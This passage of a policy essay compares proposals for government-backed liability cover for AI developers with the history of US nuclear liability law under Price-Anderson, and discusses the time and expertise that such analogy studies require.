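The third step comes directly from the 1965 amendment, and someone who studied only today's system for large reactors would miss it. The fourth is needed because AI may never have enough developers for a pool like the nuclear one. The proposal could still fail, for example if the government set its fee so low that developers took more risk.

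*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes something close to the first two steps. It suggests that the government could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions in return for covering extreme losses. It describes the government as the third layer of the American nuclear system. That was broadly true for large reactors initially, but has not been since 1982. The early version may well be the better model for a young industry with little accident data. But a legislator who thought the government still covers large reactors would miss the evidence that the government can withdraw that cover.

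California's report drew its histories and its reporting proposals from different fields, so it did not combine the methods in this way. Its tobacco history can explain why companies hide risks, but not why pilots report their mistakes. Baker's work on nuclear verification comes closer to combining them, because it examines both how inspections work and why states agreed to them.

The combined approach takes more time and more kinds of expertise. The NRC's 2021 study covered one law in one industry, and it needed ten named authors at a contractor, technical experts from across the agency and help from the insurers. An AI version would also need someone who understands how frontier models fail. A team without a historian or a nuclear lawyer can easily make mistakes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, for example, dates strict liability to the original Act of 1957, which is nine years too early.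 This error hides that the system could start without strict liability.

The work can also come too late, since Hatz notes that the most relevant analogy may change before researchers finish studying it. A legislature that needs a reporting form next month can reasonably start with a short study of existing forms and revise its own later. A liability cap deserves a longer study because it is much harder to undo. In 2024, for example, Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors under the Price-Anderson liability cap until the end of 2065, and reactors that get this protection keep it for as long as they operate.
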